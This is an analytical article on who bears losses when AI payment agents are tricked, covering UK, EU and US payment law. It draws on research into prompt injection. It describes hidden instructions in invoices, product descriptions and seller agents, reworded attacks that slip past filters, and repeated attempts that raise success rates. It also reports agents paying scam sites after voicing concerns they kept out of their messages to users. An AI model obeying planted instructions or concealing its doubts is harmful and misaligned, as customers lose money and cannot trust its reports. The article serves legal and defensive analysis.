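# Who bears the loss when an AI agent is tricked into making a payment: fraud reimbursement rules in the UK, the EU and the US

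## How do payment rules divide fraud losses, and why do AI agents cause difficulty?

When a criminal gets money out of a bank account and disappears, the loss falls on the customer, the customer's bank, the bank that received the money, or another firm involved in the payment. Fraud reimbursement rules are the part of payment law that allocates this loss. The UK, the EU and the US use much the same test, which is whether the customer authorised the payment. The bank normally refunds an unauthorised payment, while the customer normally bears the loss from an authorised one unless a special scheme for scam victims applies.

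This test is hard to apply to payment agents, which are AI systems that can prepare or send payments for a customer with little or no approval of each one. A criminal can take the customer's money by fooling the agent, without stealing a password or deceiving the customer. In that case, the customer delegated the task of paying but neither chose nor saw the fraudulent payment.

### Unauthorised and authorised payments

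Most of the rules bind payment providers, which are banks and other firms that hold payment accounts or carry out payments. The main UK rules are *The Payment Services Regulations 2017* (the 2017 Regulations), which implemented PSD2, the EU's second Payment Services Directive of 2015. Under the 2017 Regulations, a payment is authorised only if the payer has consented to it in the form agreed with the provider.

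A thief who sends £900 from a stolen phone makes an unauthorised payment. The bank must refund it as soon as practicable, and no later than the end of the next business day after learning of it. If the device was lost or stolen, the bank may deduct up to £35 from the refund, unless the customer could not have noticed the loss or theft before the payment. The customer can lose the right to a refund by acting fraudulently or with gross negligence, meaning very serious carelessness, for instance in looking after passwords.

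If the customer did consent to the payment, the customer bears the loss by default, because the bank carried out their instruction. This is easy to defend when someone regrets a purchase, but harder when a fraudster deceived them. Such deception has become common. *Agentic Payments* (2026), a briefing on the EU by the law firm Osborne Clarke, cites European reports that fraudsters increasingly manipulate people into starting payments rather than trying to defeat security checks.

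Criminals usually tell such a lie to obtain a push payment, a transfer that the payer's side sends. The customer enters the recipient's sort code and account number and tells the bank to send the money. With a card payment, by contrast, the payee's side collects the money. Deceiving someone into sending a transfer is called authorised push payment (APP) fraud. The victim may have meant to pay somebody else, or may have meant to pay this recipient but been deceived about the purpose.

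Since 7 October 2024 the UK has had a separate remedy for these victims, the UK reimbursement scheme. The Payment Systems Regulator, which supervises UK payment systems, sets out the rules in its policy statement *APP scams reimbursement requirement* (2025). The payer's provider must refund the victim up to £85,000 within five business days, though it can pause the deadline in some circumstances. It may deduct an excess of up to £100, unless the customer is vulnerable. The provider that received the money then pays half of the refund. The scheme protects individuals, charities and microenterprises (very small businesses). It covers transfers within the UK made through either Faster Payments, which handles most everyday bank transfers, or CHAPS, which mainly handles large ones. It excludes card payments, international payments and civil disputes, in which a customer has paid a genuine supplier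 but is unhappy with the goods or never received them.

How a payment is classified therefore affects how much the customer gets back and how quickly. On a £900 transfer within the UK, a customer who has kept to the rules gets back at least £865 by the next business day if the payment was unauthorised, and at least £800 within about a week if it was APP fraud. If it was neither, the bank owes no refund under either set of rules.

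### Which rules apply where

The EU still applies PSD2, which each member state has written into national law. EU lawmakers have agreed a third directive, PSD3, and a directly binding Payment Services Regulation (the EU Regulation). According to *Liability Moves Upstream*, a bulletin from the fraud-prevention company ThreatMark, the new package will require payment providers to reimburse victims of scams in which the criminal poses as their bank. In the US, the main federal rule is Regulation E, which was made under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and covers electronic transfers from consumer accounts.

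| | Customer did not authorise the payment | Customer authorised it because of a deception |
|---|---|---|
| UK | Refund under the 2017 Regulations | Refund under the UK reimbursement scheme, for transfers within the UK |
| EU | Refund under national laws that carry out PSD2 | No general refund under PSD2; the EU Regulation adds one for bank impersonation scams |
| US | Regulation E limits the consumer's loss | No equivalent of the UK scheme in Regulation E |

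None of these rules has provisions specific to AI agents. Payment Expert's *Why AI payments could trigger the next consumer crisis* (2025), a trade-press column, describes the UK scheme, PSD2 and Regulation E as rules that were not designed for them. Osborne Clarke confirms that the EU has no special regime for payments by agents, so PSD2 and its authentication standards apply as they do to any other payment.

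### Where agents strain the distinction

The Payment Systems Regulator describes an ordinary push payment as one in which a person logs in, enters the recipient's details and authorises the payment. One person does all three within a minute or so. Both categories of payment law assume this sequence. A payment is unauthorised if the wrong person completed the steps and authorised if the right person did, even if they acted under a false belief.

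When an AI agent makes payments, the customer's consent and the choice of payee can happen at different times. A customer may agree in March to let the agent pay bills in general, and the agent may pick a particular payee in June. Authentication can be separated from the payment in the same way. UK and EU rules require a provider to apply strong customer authentication when a customer starts an electronic payment. The customer must supply at least two independent proofs, drawn from something they know (a PIN), have (a phone) or are (a fingerprint). *Agentic AI in the payments chain* (2026), by the law firm Freshfields, observes that software cannot supply these proofs in the conventional sense. It describes a workaround in which the customer passes the check once and the agent then presents a time-limited token as evidence. The token is good evidence that the customer was present when the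 arrangement began, but no evidence that they would have accepted the payee the agent later chose.

A third firm, Pinsent Masons, also thinks strong customer authentication is ill-suited to agents that make many payments on a consumer's behalf, and finds it unclear who is liable when one of those payments goes wrong. Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026) finds the difficulty in cases where the agent stays within a broad permission but does something the customer could not reasonably have expected. It distinguishes these from cases where a criminal breaks into an account and sends himself money, which is still theft whether or not an AI tool was involved. Ashfords argues that if customers bore the loss from every unexpected payment, they would have little reason to trust agents, but if providers bore it, useful automation might not pay for itself.

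Customers risk having such a payment covered by neither remedy. *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a December 2026 commentary by Arzu Abbasova for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British security think tank, explains how this could happen in the UK. The bank can argue that the customer knowingly gave the agent authority to pay, so the payment was authorised and the ordinary refund does not apply. The scam scheme may not apply either, because its definition refers to a fraudster who manipulates a *consumer*, and here the fraudster manipulated software. The bank would not necessarily win, because the extent of the customer's consent depends on a detailed legal test.

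The UK government accepts that its payment rules fit AI agents poorly. Its *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026), published in July, notes that the 2017 Regulations predate the development of AI and invites views on whether the provisions on consent, authentication and liability for unauthorised payments need updating. The government has also committed to revoking the regulations on strong customer authentication so that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the main UK financial regulator, can write more flexible rules. In October the FCA set out plans for a framework on agents' identity, delegated authority and accountability, according to PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026).

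### How an agent reaches the money

AI agents access customers' accounts in different ways, and the method affects what the bank can see and which firms stand between the customer and the payee.

A bank may supply the agent itself, in which case one firm holds the account, runs the software and executes the payment. Banks are moving in this direction. Tech.eu's *Zopa moves into AI voice banking services* (2026) describes a voice service that the British bank Zopa presents as a quicker way for customers to manage money. A voice assistant becomes a payment agent once it can send money with little or no approval from the customer.

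An outside agent comes from another company, which the customer has allowed to access the account. The crudest way to give access is to hand over the username and password. The agent then logs in as the customer, and unless the bank can tell software from a person, it sees a normal session with correct credentials. Four large American banks now turn away agents that use a customer's login, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026). *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that Citi bars outside agents from logging in or making transactions, though customers may still let certain data-sharing services read their account information. It also reports that Bank of America wants a human to approve money leaving an account, and is keeping its limits in place while it works out who is ultimately liable for payments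 that an AI authorises. By November, major US banks were telling customers that they would be on their own if an agent made a mistake or was hacked, according to *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* (Collins, 2026).

Open banking gives an outside agent a more formal way to access a customer's account. It is a regulated system that lets customers allow other firms to see their bank data or start payments from their accounts, without those firms posing as the customer. A firm that starts payments this way is itself a payment provider under the 2017 Regulations. It must identify itself to the bank each time, and it must not change the amount, the payee or any other feature of a transaction that the payer has notified to it. The bank must treat the order like one that came directly from the customer unless it has objective reasons not to. It may deny the firm access only for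 justified and documented reasons related to unauthorised or fraudulent access. On 27 November 2026, the open banking company TrueLayer and the pizza chain Papa Johns announced what they call the UK's first agentic payment of this type. The chain's AI agent helps the customer order and then pays directly from a bank account that the customer has linked. Lloyds and NatWest are among the participating banks.

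Finally, an agent may hold a card token, a substitute for the card number that works only for that agent. Freshfields reports that card networks have announced such tokens, with spending limits that the consumer can set. The shop's side still collects the money, so this is a card payment and the UK reimbursement scheme does not cover it.

On any of these routes, the customer or the supplier can choose how much the agent does alone. Some services ask the customer to confirm each payment, while others let the agent spend from a pre-funded wallet, up to a cap, without confirmation.

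### The invoice case

A householder lets an AI agent pay household bills under £1,000. A builder sends a £900 invoice for finished work, but the file also contains instructions, hidden from human readers, to pay a criminal's bank account instead. In this technique, called prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that an AI system reads so that the system will follow them as if they came from its user. Whether it works depends on the agent and its safeguards. If it does, the criminal receives the £900 and the builder is still unpaid.

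The invoice case adapts a hypothetical from RUSI in which the victim is a microbusiness that uses an agent to settle routine invoices below £1,000. It replaces the microbusiness with a private household, sets a fixed sum, and adds four variants that each change one or two facts.

In variant A, the bank's own agent reads the invoice, accepts the new details and sends the money as a push payment without asking the householder. The householder had given permission to pay bills under £1,000, and this looked like one, but it is unclear whether that permission covers a payment when a criminal chose the recipient. The bank also has two roles, since it supplied the agent that was tricked and is the firm the householder would ask for a refund.

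In Variant B, an outside agent uses the householder's own login, so the bank receives the correct username and password and an ordinary instruction to pay. Consent is as doubtful as before, but the householder may also have mishandled the password. Under the 2017 Regulations, customers must take all reasonable steps to keep their security credentials safe. It is unclear whether giving them to an AI company breaks that duty, and badly enough to lose a refund. A bank that had warned its customers against sharing logins with agents would certainly argue that it does.

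In Variant C, the agent only prepares the payment, and the householder approves it after seeing a screen with £900, the builder's name and an account number. Few people would recognise their builder's account number. This is close to the familiar scam in which a criminal emails a false invoice to the victim, except that the criminal's message went to the software and the householder saw only what the software passed on. The open questions are whether this counts as deceiving the householder and whether it matters how much the screen showed.

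Variant D involves no fraud. The invoice has no hidden text, but it gives bank details for both the builder and the merchant who supplied his bricks, and the agent misreads it and pays the merchant. The merchant is honest but now holds £900 that it has no claim to. Ashfords gives a similar example, in which an agent pays a genuine invoice twice after misreading an update. The UK reimbursement scheme is a remedy for deception, not simple error. It leaves open whether permission to pay bills includes consent to the agent's mistakes and, if it does, whether the householder can recover the money from the merchant or from whoever supplied the agent.

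## How are payment agents manipulated, and how often does it work?

Payment agents run on language models, which receive everything they work with as one stream of text. In the invoice case, the model receives the supplier's rules, the householder's request and the contents of the builder's file together. Labels mark where each part came from, and training teaches the model to give some labels more weight than others, but does not guarantee that it will. Text in the file can therefore have the same effect as an order from the householder.

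Sometimes an agent's software mislabels who sent a message. In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) tested OpenClaw, an AI agent that works with its user's files, email and chat accounts. The software labelled group-chat messages as the user's when passing them to the model, so strangers in the chat could give the agent orders. All 15 attacks sent this way succeeded on each of the five models tested.

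The success of an attack also depends on where the hostile text appears. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) placed identical hostile text either in the data a software tool returned to the agent or in the description of what the tool was for. On Gemini 3 Flash, the attack worked 8.8% of the time in the data and 74.6% in the description. On GPT-4.1 the pattern was reversed, with 54.9% in the data and 6.8% in the description. A bank that compared models by testing only one of these placements could easily choose the wrong one.

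An attack may change what the agent does or only the facts it works from. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) gives an example of each. In the first, the agent should move a refund into savings but pays a bill instead. In the second, the agent splits the cost of a dinner as asked but sends the wrong amount because of a false correction to the total. The invoice case falls between the two, because the agent tries to pay a bill, as the householder wanted, and the hidden text changes only the payee.

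### Invoices and emails

Zhao and colleagues gave the AI agent OpenClaw live test accounts and a real cryptocurrency wallet with a small balance, then ran 169 attacks with five aims, one of which was to make it send cryptocurrency to the attacker. The share of attacks that succeeded ranged from 10.7% with Claude Opus 4.6 to 29.6% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Depending on the model, attacks by email succeeded in 2% to 20% of cases, and attacks through files on the agent's own computer in 0% to 50%. Each model faced only 50 cases of each type, so the 2% is a single success.

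*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger test, a public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios, including some in finance and online shopping. Success rates ran from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could see the agent's earlier conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, so the organisers treat these rates as an upper bound for attacks of this type. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the action and its final reply gave the user no sign of the attack.

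Newer models are harder to manipulate. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that no attack worked on Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 5.5% against its predecessor, Opus 4.8. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol.

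Even a low success rate matters because criminals can try again. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 while it operated a computer through the screen worked 17.8% of the time on one attempt. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. A criminal can send many versions of an invoice to one household, or one version to thousands, at almost no cost.

Some of an agent's safety also comes from asking for missing details. *Render Before Reading* (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated tasks that includes banking. With its default instructions, the model never fell for an attack, but it often put off payments when details were missing. The testers then told it that it had enough information and should not ask for clarification. Suppliers who want convenient agents have a reason to give a similar instruction.

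### Fake shops

A fake shop can trick an agent without hidden text, because the agent is doing what its user asked on a site built to deceive people. In *ScamWorld*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 363 reported scam websites so that agents could use them safely, each with a warning sign before the final step. They tested agents on six models, mostly smaller, cheaper ones. The agents completed the scam in 11% to 35% of cases, depending on the model. They went ahead with 28% of the scams that asked for a payment, but only 2% of those that asked for passwords, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet.

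In 45% of the runs where an agent fell for the scam, it had mentioned a specific risk and then paid anyway. One agent paid a 200-rouble fee to withdraw a 100-rouble bonus. Agents that paid despite voicing a concern usually gave the user's request as their reason, and some treated a spending limit as approval for unexpected fees. When Wu and colleagues asked the same models whether sites were scams, the models identified 97% of the scam sites.

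Some agents in the test reasoned much like the bank, which argues that a customer who delegates payments has authorised them. Others treated the same type of request as a limit on what they could accept, and stopped. The study had no human comparison group, so it cannot show whether customers would have done better on these sites.

### Other agents

An agent may also deal with a seller's agent, which can lie to it. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market from Microsoft, had AI assistants shop for customers among agents that represented restaurants and building contractors. Some sellers put fake awards, invented reviews, scare stories about competitors or hidden instructions (prompt injection) in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of this, but prompt injection often led GPT-4o and two small open models to send every payment to the dishonest seller. Every model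 also favoured the first offer it received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time. A fraudster who replies quickly would benefit even without hidden instructions.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, a set of shared technical rules for purchases by agents, uses digital signatures to record what the customer wanted, what was in the basket and what payment they approved, so that nobody can alter the order afterwards. In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Gupta (2026) built a shopping agent on the protocol and hid an instruction in one product's description. The agent ranked that product first in all ten trials, and in six of them the choice clearly contradicted what the user had asked for. The signatures remained valid throughout, because they prove that the customer approved the basket but not that the agent filled it as the customer had asked. Ten trials on one older model, Gemini 2.5 Flash,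 are little evidence of how often the attack would work elsewhere, but the protocol has this weakness whatever the success rate.

### What defences can and cannot do

The simplest defence is a warning. Wu and colleagues added one sentence to the user's request, saying that some websites might be scams and that the agent should check before paying. This cut the share of successful scams by 24 percentage points, but it also cut the share of purchases completed on honest sites by 3 points. Telling the agents that their payments were real and irreversible made almost no difference.

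Filters try to remove hostile text before the model reads it. *AutoDojo* (2026) describes a case very close to the invoice case, in which the benchmark's designers planted an instruction in a bill that a user had asked the agent to pay. One filter stopped the standard attack every time, so the designers also ran a harder test, using an attack reworded to get past that filter. Dziemian and colleagues note that adapted attacks have beaten defences that had reported no successful attacks.

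A more reliable method is to put a fixed check outside the model, where an attacker's text cannot influence it. In *APort Vault*, Uchibeke (2026) offered $6,500 in prizes to people who could talk an agent at a simulated bank into breaking its payment rules, then replayed the resulting 4,371 attacks on 14 models. Where the rules allowed only approved payees, the models without the check paid somebody else in 140 of 76,842 runs, or about 0.2%. When a program compared each payee with the approved list, this happened in none of 69,297 runs. Uchibeke's company develops the check, but a simple comparison of names with a list would be expected to give this result.

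Uchibeke's easiest level allowed any payee, and there the models made or tried to make a payment in 10.9% of runs, with individual models ranging from zero to 42.4%. The check let nearly all of these payments through because they were within the rules. The householder in the invoice case gave a similar permission, which limited the amount but not the payee. A list of approved payees would have stopped the £900 payment, but it would also have stopped a payment to a new, honest builder until the householder added him.

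Zhao and colleagues combined a filter with fixed rules that could allow an action, block it or refer it to a person. With GPT-5.3-Codex, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 27.2% to zero, and the defence interrupted only 9 of 899 actions during ordinary work. However, they wrote the rules with these attacks in mind and tested them on one model.

An agent can also be easier to trick when it has to find the relevant rules itself. *FraudBench* (2026) tested how well agents that apply a bank's policies resist fraudsters who change their approach. In early results, Gemini 3.6 Flash resisted 64.5% of the attacks when it was given the relevant policy, but 51.0% when it had to find the policy among 698 documents.

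Human approval is the remaining safeguard, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* advises keeping it mandatory for payments. The value of approval depends on what the person approving the payment sees, and in variant C the manipulated agent has filled in the screen that person sees.

### Real cases

The copycat Russell & Bromley shops are a real example of criminals reaching customers through an AI system. The British footwear brand went into administration in January 2026, and its website disappeared after the retailer Next bought the brand. According to RUSI, fraudsters set up copies of the site to catch customers still looking for it. In June, Retail Gazette's *Scam warning as fake retailer websites appearing in ChatGPT search results* (2026) reported that Ask Silver, a scam-checking service, had found ChatGPT citing fake Russell & Bromley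 and Dunelm sites as sources for shopping advice. Futurism adds that the fake sites came up even when the question named the brand and asked for its popular bags.

National Trading Standards' *‘Poisoned’ AI models recommending scam websites to consumers* states that scam sites take payment for goods that never arrive, and that AI recommendations bring them hundreds of visitors a day. It blames criminals who plant documents in the data used to train AI models. It cites research showing that this is possible, but gives no proof that it happened here. A search that found copies of the Russell & Bromley site because the real shop had closed would explain that case equally well.

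In these cases the AI system recommended the shop and the customer decided to pay, so they are not examples of a payment agent sending money to a criminal. RUSI's invoice example was hypothetical, and the test results cannot show how many customers have lost money this way.

### What banks have put into use

The risk from a bank's own agent depends on whether it can send money, to whom, up to what amount and with whose approval. Zopa's description of its voice service does not make any of these points clear. The Papa Johns agent, which does not belong to a bank, has a narrower job, and an agent that pays only one merchant gives a criminal little room to change the payee.

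Banks' existing controls may not suit either type. Two industry leaders say banks did not build their fraud and identity checks for software that acts as the customer (Pape, 2026, *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*). Some large US banks have responded by blocking outside agents, but this does not protect customers from weaknesses in a bank's own agent.

### Who could have prevented the loss, and who could have noticed

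The firm that supplies the agent can act in every case because it chooses the model, filters and payee rules, and decides when the agent must ask for approval. The customer's ability to act varies much more.

| Failure | Who could have prevented it | Could the customer have noticed before the money left? |
|---|---|---|
| Variant A: the bank's own agent follows hidden text | The bank, both as supplier of the agent and as holder of the account | No. The text was invisible and there was no approval step |
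| Variant B: an outside agent does the same with the customer's login | The agent's supplier; the customer, by not sharing the login; the bank, if it spotted the software or the unusual payee | No |
| Variant C: the customer approves a payment that the agent prepared | The agent's supplier, by marking the account as new; the customer, by checking it with the builder | Only with a warning or an independent check |
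| Variant D: the agent misreads an honest invoice | The agent's supplier, by making it ask when an invoice shows two accounts | Not unless the agent asked |
| An agent buys from a fake shop | The agent's supplier, with a warning or a check on the seller; the customer, by choosing the shop | Perhaps, if they looked at the site |

The customer may not be able to reconstruct the failure afterwards either. Dziemian and colleagues point out that many agents record their actions, but that the records are too long and complex for users to inspect effectively. In the fake-shop tests, Wu and colleagues examined 220 runs in which the agent had noted a specific risk, written a message with its final action and gone ahead. In 164 of them, the concern appeared only in the model's internal reasoning. The agent's supplier may be able to retrieve that reasoning, but a customer asking for a refund would normally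 have only the messages.

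## When does a customer's consent cover a payment that an agent makes?

The householder in the invoice case gave the agent one permission, to pay household bills under £1,000, and the agent paid £900 to a criminal. Whether the bank must refund the money depends first on whether that permission covered the payment. The UK and the EU use almost the same test of consent, but no court in either appears to have applied it to an AI agent. The wording of the test settles some questions, and the best guides to the rest are cases in which one person gave payment orders on another's behalf. Those cases do not all favour the same side.

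### The test of consent

Regulation 67 of *The Payment Services Regulations 2017* requires the payer to consent in the form agreed with their own provider. The consent can cover a single payment or a series, and the payer can give it before the payment or, if the provider has agreed, afterwards. The payer can also give consent through the payee or through a payment initiation service, a firm that starts payments by open banking.

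Article 64 of PSD2 (*Directive (EU) 2015/2366 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2015) is nearly identical, but also states that a payment without consent is unauthorised.

Customers can consent in advance to a series of payments, so they need not approve each payment that an agent makes. But neither text specifies how closely the customer must define the series. A standing order fixes the payee, the amount and the dates, while a direct debit fixes the payee and leaves the amount open. In its *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation*, the UK government proposes letting payment initiation firms lodge a mandate for a series of payments with the customer's bank, and it presents the benefit as more control over amount and timing. A permission to pay "household bills" is looser than any of these because it does not identify the payees.

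The agreed form of consent matters as much as the consent itself. *AI Powered Payment Agents*, a briefing by the law firm Ashurst, points out that this form must be agreed between the customer and their own payment provider. A customer who tells a shop or an AI company that an agent may use their card may therefore not have consented in a form that the card issuer accepted. Conversely, a payment can follow the agreed procedure, with the right password and code, and still be unauthorised because the customer never consented to it.

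Customers can withdraw consent to a single payment until the order becomes irrevocable. They can withdraw consent to a series at any time, and later payments in the series are then unauthorised. If the householder cancels the agent's permission in July, a payment in August is unauthorised even if the agent's access still works. Withdrawing consent does not affect the £900 already paid.

### Two readings of a general permission

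On the broad reading of consent, a customer who delegates paying to an agent consents to whatever payments it makes. Frances Coyle gives the reasoning for this in *When Artificial Intelligence Buys the Wrong Thing*, a post on the University of Oxford's law faculty blog. In practice, consent usually happens at authentication, and a consumer who authenticates a payment must ordinarily stand by it, even if an AI system chose the goods and filled in the details. She concludes that a payment by a deceived agent may still be legally authorised even though the customer exercised no real judgment when it was made. This reading is practical because the bank can check that the customer set up the agent but usually cannot see what the customer asked it to do. The customer also chose to delegate and benefits from the convenience.

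On the narrow reading, consent covers only payments within the mandate. The law firm Taylor Wessing takes this view of PSD2 and thinks a bank's terms can let a customer consent to a series of payments by an agent, but that the consent would have to be limited to the criteria in the customer's prompt. If a purchase does not meet all of them, the payment would generally be unauthorised and the provider would generally bear the loss.

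| What the agent does under a permission to pay household bills below £1,000 | Broad reading | Narrow reading |
|---|---|---|
| Amount: pays a genuine bill of £1,200 | Authorised, unless the bank itself agreed to the limit | Unauthorised |
| Payee: pays £900 to an account that a criminal inserted | Authorised | Unauthorised |
| Purpose: buys £900 of gift cards | Authorised | Unauthorised |

The amount is the easiest of the three to check, because a bank can enforce a limit it knows about. But a limit on each payment does not cap the total. A criminal who wants £1,800 can have the agent send £900 twice, and both payments will be within the limit. The payee is harder to check, because the householder's permission did not name anyone. On the narrow reading, it covered people the householder owed money to, and the bank has no direct way to know who they are. Purpose is harder still, because a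 transfer carries almost no evidence of what it was for.

Taken to its limit, the broad reading would mean that no payment made by a customer's agent could be unauthorised. If hidden text in one invoice made the agent send £900 to a criminal every day for 30 days, all £27,000 would count as authorised because the customer had authenticated once. The same would be true if a criminal took complete control of the agent, although a customer would have a right to a refund if a thief made the same payments with a stolen phone. Few lawyers would accept that result, so the broad reading needs a limit.

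The narrow reading also has awkward results. If a payment is unauthorised whenever the agent misses one of the customer's criteria, a bank would have to refund the payment for a jacket in the wrong colour by the end of the next business day. Customers who wrote vague prompts could decide afterwards what they had meant. If the bank did not provide the agent, it would also bear the consequences of instructions it had never seen. Ashfords proposes a middle course of asking whether the agent acted within the substance of the authority it was given. That test is sensible, but a court would still need a way to apply it.

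### What *Philipp v Barclays* decided

The UK Supreme Court's decision in *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC* (2023) sets one limit on the narrow reading. In 2018 criminals persuaded Fiona Philipp and her husband that they had to move their money to "safe accounts". Mrs Philipp went to a Barclays branch twice and ordered transfers totalling £700,000 to the United Arab Emirates. The bank phoned her each time, and she confirmed the transfer. She later argued that Barclays should have refused because it had reasonable grounds to believe that someone was defrauding her.

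The court unanimously rejected the argument. A bank has a strict duty to carry out a customer's clear instruction, and whether the payment is wise is not the bank's concern unless the contract provides otherwise. Mrs Philipp had still decided to pay, even though she was deceived, so her consent and her order to the bank were valid. The deception gave her a claim against the fraudsters. The court also let her continue with a different claim, that Barclays should have tried sooner to recall the money. It left the wider question of who should bear such losses to Parliament and regulators, who were by then preparing the UK reimbursement scheme.

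Under the judgment, the householder cannot win simply by proving that they would have refused the payment had they known the truth. Mrs Philipp's payments defeated her purpose, which was to protect her savings, yet they were still authorised. The householder needs to argue instead that they never made a decision about this payment. Mrs Philipp chose the sums and the accounts, whereas the householder chose only a category of payments, and the dispute is about whether this one belongs to it.

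Whether consent covers a payment may depend on how the permission describes the payments it allows. Permission to "pay my bills" covers only real debts, so it excludes a payment to a stranger. If the permission is to "pay whatever the agent takes to be a bill", it also covers payments the agent makes after mistaking something else for a bill. A bank that drafts its own terms has good reason to prefer the broader wording. Such a term might be unenforceable in the UK, where unfair terms do not bind consumers, but no reported case seems to have tested one.

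### Actual and apparent authority

Mrs Philipp had relied on older cases in which someone other than the customer gave the order, such as a company director who signed cheques. The Supreme Court explained those cases through the law of agency, which governs what happens when one person (the principal) lets another act for them. The person or company that acts is the agent, called a "legal agent" here to avoid confusion with software.

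A legal agent has actual authority to do whatever the agent and the principal have agreed. Courts read such agreements according to their purpose, even when the wording is very broad. In the 1920s Sir Harold Reckitt gave his solicitor, Lord Terrington, power to manage his affairs while he was abroad, and told his bank that the power to sign cheques applied "without restriction". Terrington used one of the cheques towards a Rolls-Royce for himself. In 1929 the House of Lords held that the permission did not cover this. Viscount Sumner wrote that trust on that scale would be "beyond the limits even of romance". The case is strong evidence against the extreme version of the broad reading, because Sir Harold's wording was at least as generous as anything the householder agreed to.

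But Terrington was dishonest, and the Supreme Court drew from such cases the principle that authority covers only honest action in the principal's interests. A manipulated payment agent is not trying to enrich itself. It is more like an honest bookkeeper who has power to pay invoices and pays a forged one. The bookkeeper is trying to serve the employer and is doing the type of task the employer assigned, so there is a good case that the payment is within actual authority. This comparison is the bank's best argument in the invoice case.

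The householder can reply that a forged invoice differs from a forged order. Suppose a criminal writes to the bookkeeper in the employer's name and tells him to pay a new account. The employer never gave that order, and actual authority depends only on what the principal and the legal agent have agreed, so the letter does not authorise the bookkeeper to pay. Prompt injection often works this way, because the model follows the hidden text as if its user had written it. But a criminal could instead hide a false statement, such as "our bank details have changed", which is like the forged invoice. It would be strange if the refund depended on how the criminal phrased the text.

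A mandate that identifies the payees would avoid much of the difficulty over consent. RUSI distinguishes permission to pay existing suppliers at verified bank details from wider permission to choose who gets paid, and finds the rules unclear on which of these a customer grants when setting up an agent. If the permission is the narrower one, it doesn't cover a payment to a new account number, however the criminal introduced that number.

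Even where actual authority is missing, the bank can sometimes rely on apparent authority. This arises when the customer has led the bank to believe that someone may act for them, and the bank reasonably relies on that. The customer must then honour the transaction. The Supreme Court confirmed that these rules protect individuals as well as companies, and that a bank loses the benefit of apparent authority if it fails to make the inquiries a reasonable banker would have made. The bank then cannot charge the customer's account, and the customer does not have to prove that the inquiries would have uncovered the fraud.

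What counts as a reasonable inquiry depends on factors such as the amount, the urgency, any unusual features and the means available for checking. A £900 transfer is small and banks process enormous numbers of payments quickly, both of which favour the bank. But if the bank knows that an AI agent chose a payee the customer has never paid before, that is an unusual feature, and the bank could easily check by messaging the customer's phone.

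EU law may leave banks less room to rely on appearances. The closest case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *UA mod »Eurobank Bulgaria« AD* (2024). An Italian investor discovered in February 2018 that his account at a Bulgarian bank, which he believed held almost €1 million, contained about €16,000. A stranger had made six transfers totalling €982,000 by presenting a copy of a power of attorney. The copy carried a valid official certificate, but the notary named on it said the document was false.

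The court accepted that a customer can consent to payments through a power of attorney, within the authority it grants. But it held that when the customer disputes that authority, correct-looking paperwork is not enough, and the bank must prove that the customer consented by the agreed procedure. It also held that member states cannot use national rules to reduce the bank's liability. The Bulgarian court had been considering one such rule, which has much the same effect as apparent authority: it releases a debtor who in good faith pays a person who clearly appears entitled to the money.

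The judgment does not decide the invoice case. The court was interpreting the 2007 directive that PSD2 replaced, although the consent rule is almost unchanged. The case also concerned a disputed document, whereas the householder did give the agent a permission. UK courts may consider the judgment but do not have to follow it, because it came after the UK had left the EU's legal system.

### Can software be an agent in law?

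Despite its name, an AI agent cannot be a legal agent on ordinary principles. Authority depends on an agreement between the principal and the legal agent, and a program cannot agree to anything, owe a duty or pay damages. Payment law makes no exception. Ashurst observes that the EU and UK rules both include a commercial agent who acts for a payer or payee, but that neither provides for AI in that role.

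A court could instead treat the software as the customer's tool, so that its orders count as the customer's own. This would normally favour the bank, whose duty under *Philipp* is to carry out a customer's clear order. But orders that a thief sends from a customer's stolen phone are unauthorised, even though the phone is the customer's tool. The court would have to decide whether a criminal who uses an invoice to steer an agent is operating it, as the thief operates the phone, or has only lied to the customer who operates it.

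Alternatively, the company that runs the software could be the legal agent. A company can make agreements and be held liable for breaking them, so actual and apparent authority apply to it without difficulty. This approach fits an outside agent, especially one from a regulated open banking firm. The firm can pass the customer's consent to the bank, but it cannot supply consent that the customer did not give. Under both approaches, consent depends on what the householder permitted. They differ mainly in who might be liable to the householder afterwards.

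### Whose instrument is the bank's own agent?

The analysis changes in variant A, where the bank supplied the AI agent. A bank that makes a payment is already acting as its customer's legal agent, as the Supreme Court restated in *Philipp*. A householder who tells the bank's software to pay the bills is most naturally described as instructing the bank, which uses the software to work out what to do. The human equivalent is a branch manager who agrees to settle a customer's bills, believes a forged letter and sends the builder's money to a stranger. The customer could argue with some force that the bank made the mistake.

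Part of the *Philipp* judgment that favours customers supports that view. A bank must obey clear instructions without question, but where an instruction is unclear, or leaves the bank a choice about how to carry it out, the bank must use reasonable skill and care to find out what the customer wants. If it acts on a plainly ambiguous order without clarifying it, it goes beyond its mandate and cannot debit the customer's account. "Pay my bills" leaves nearly every choice to the bank, including the payee.

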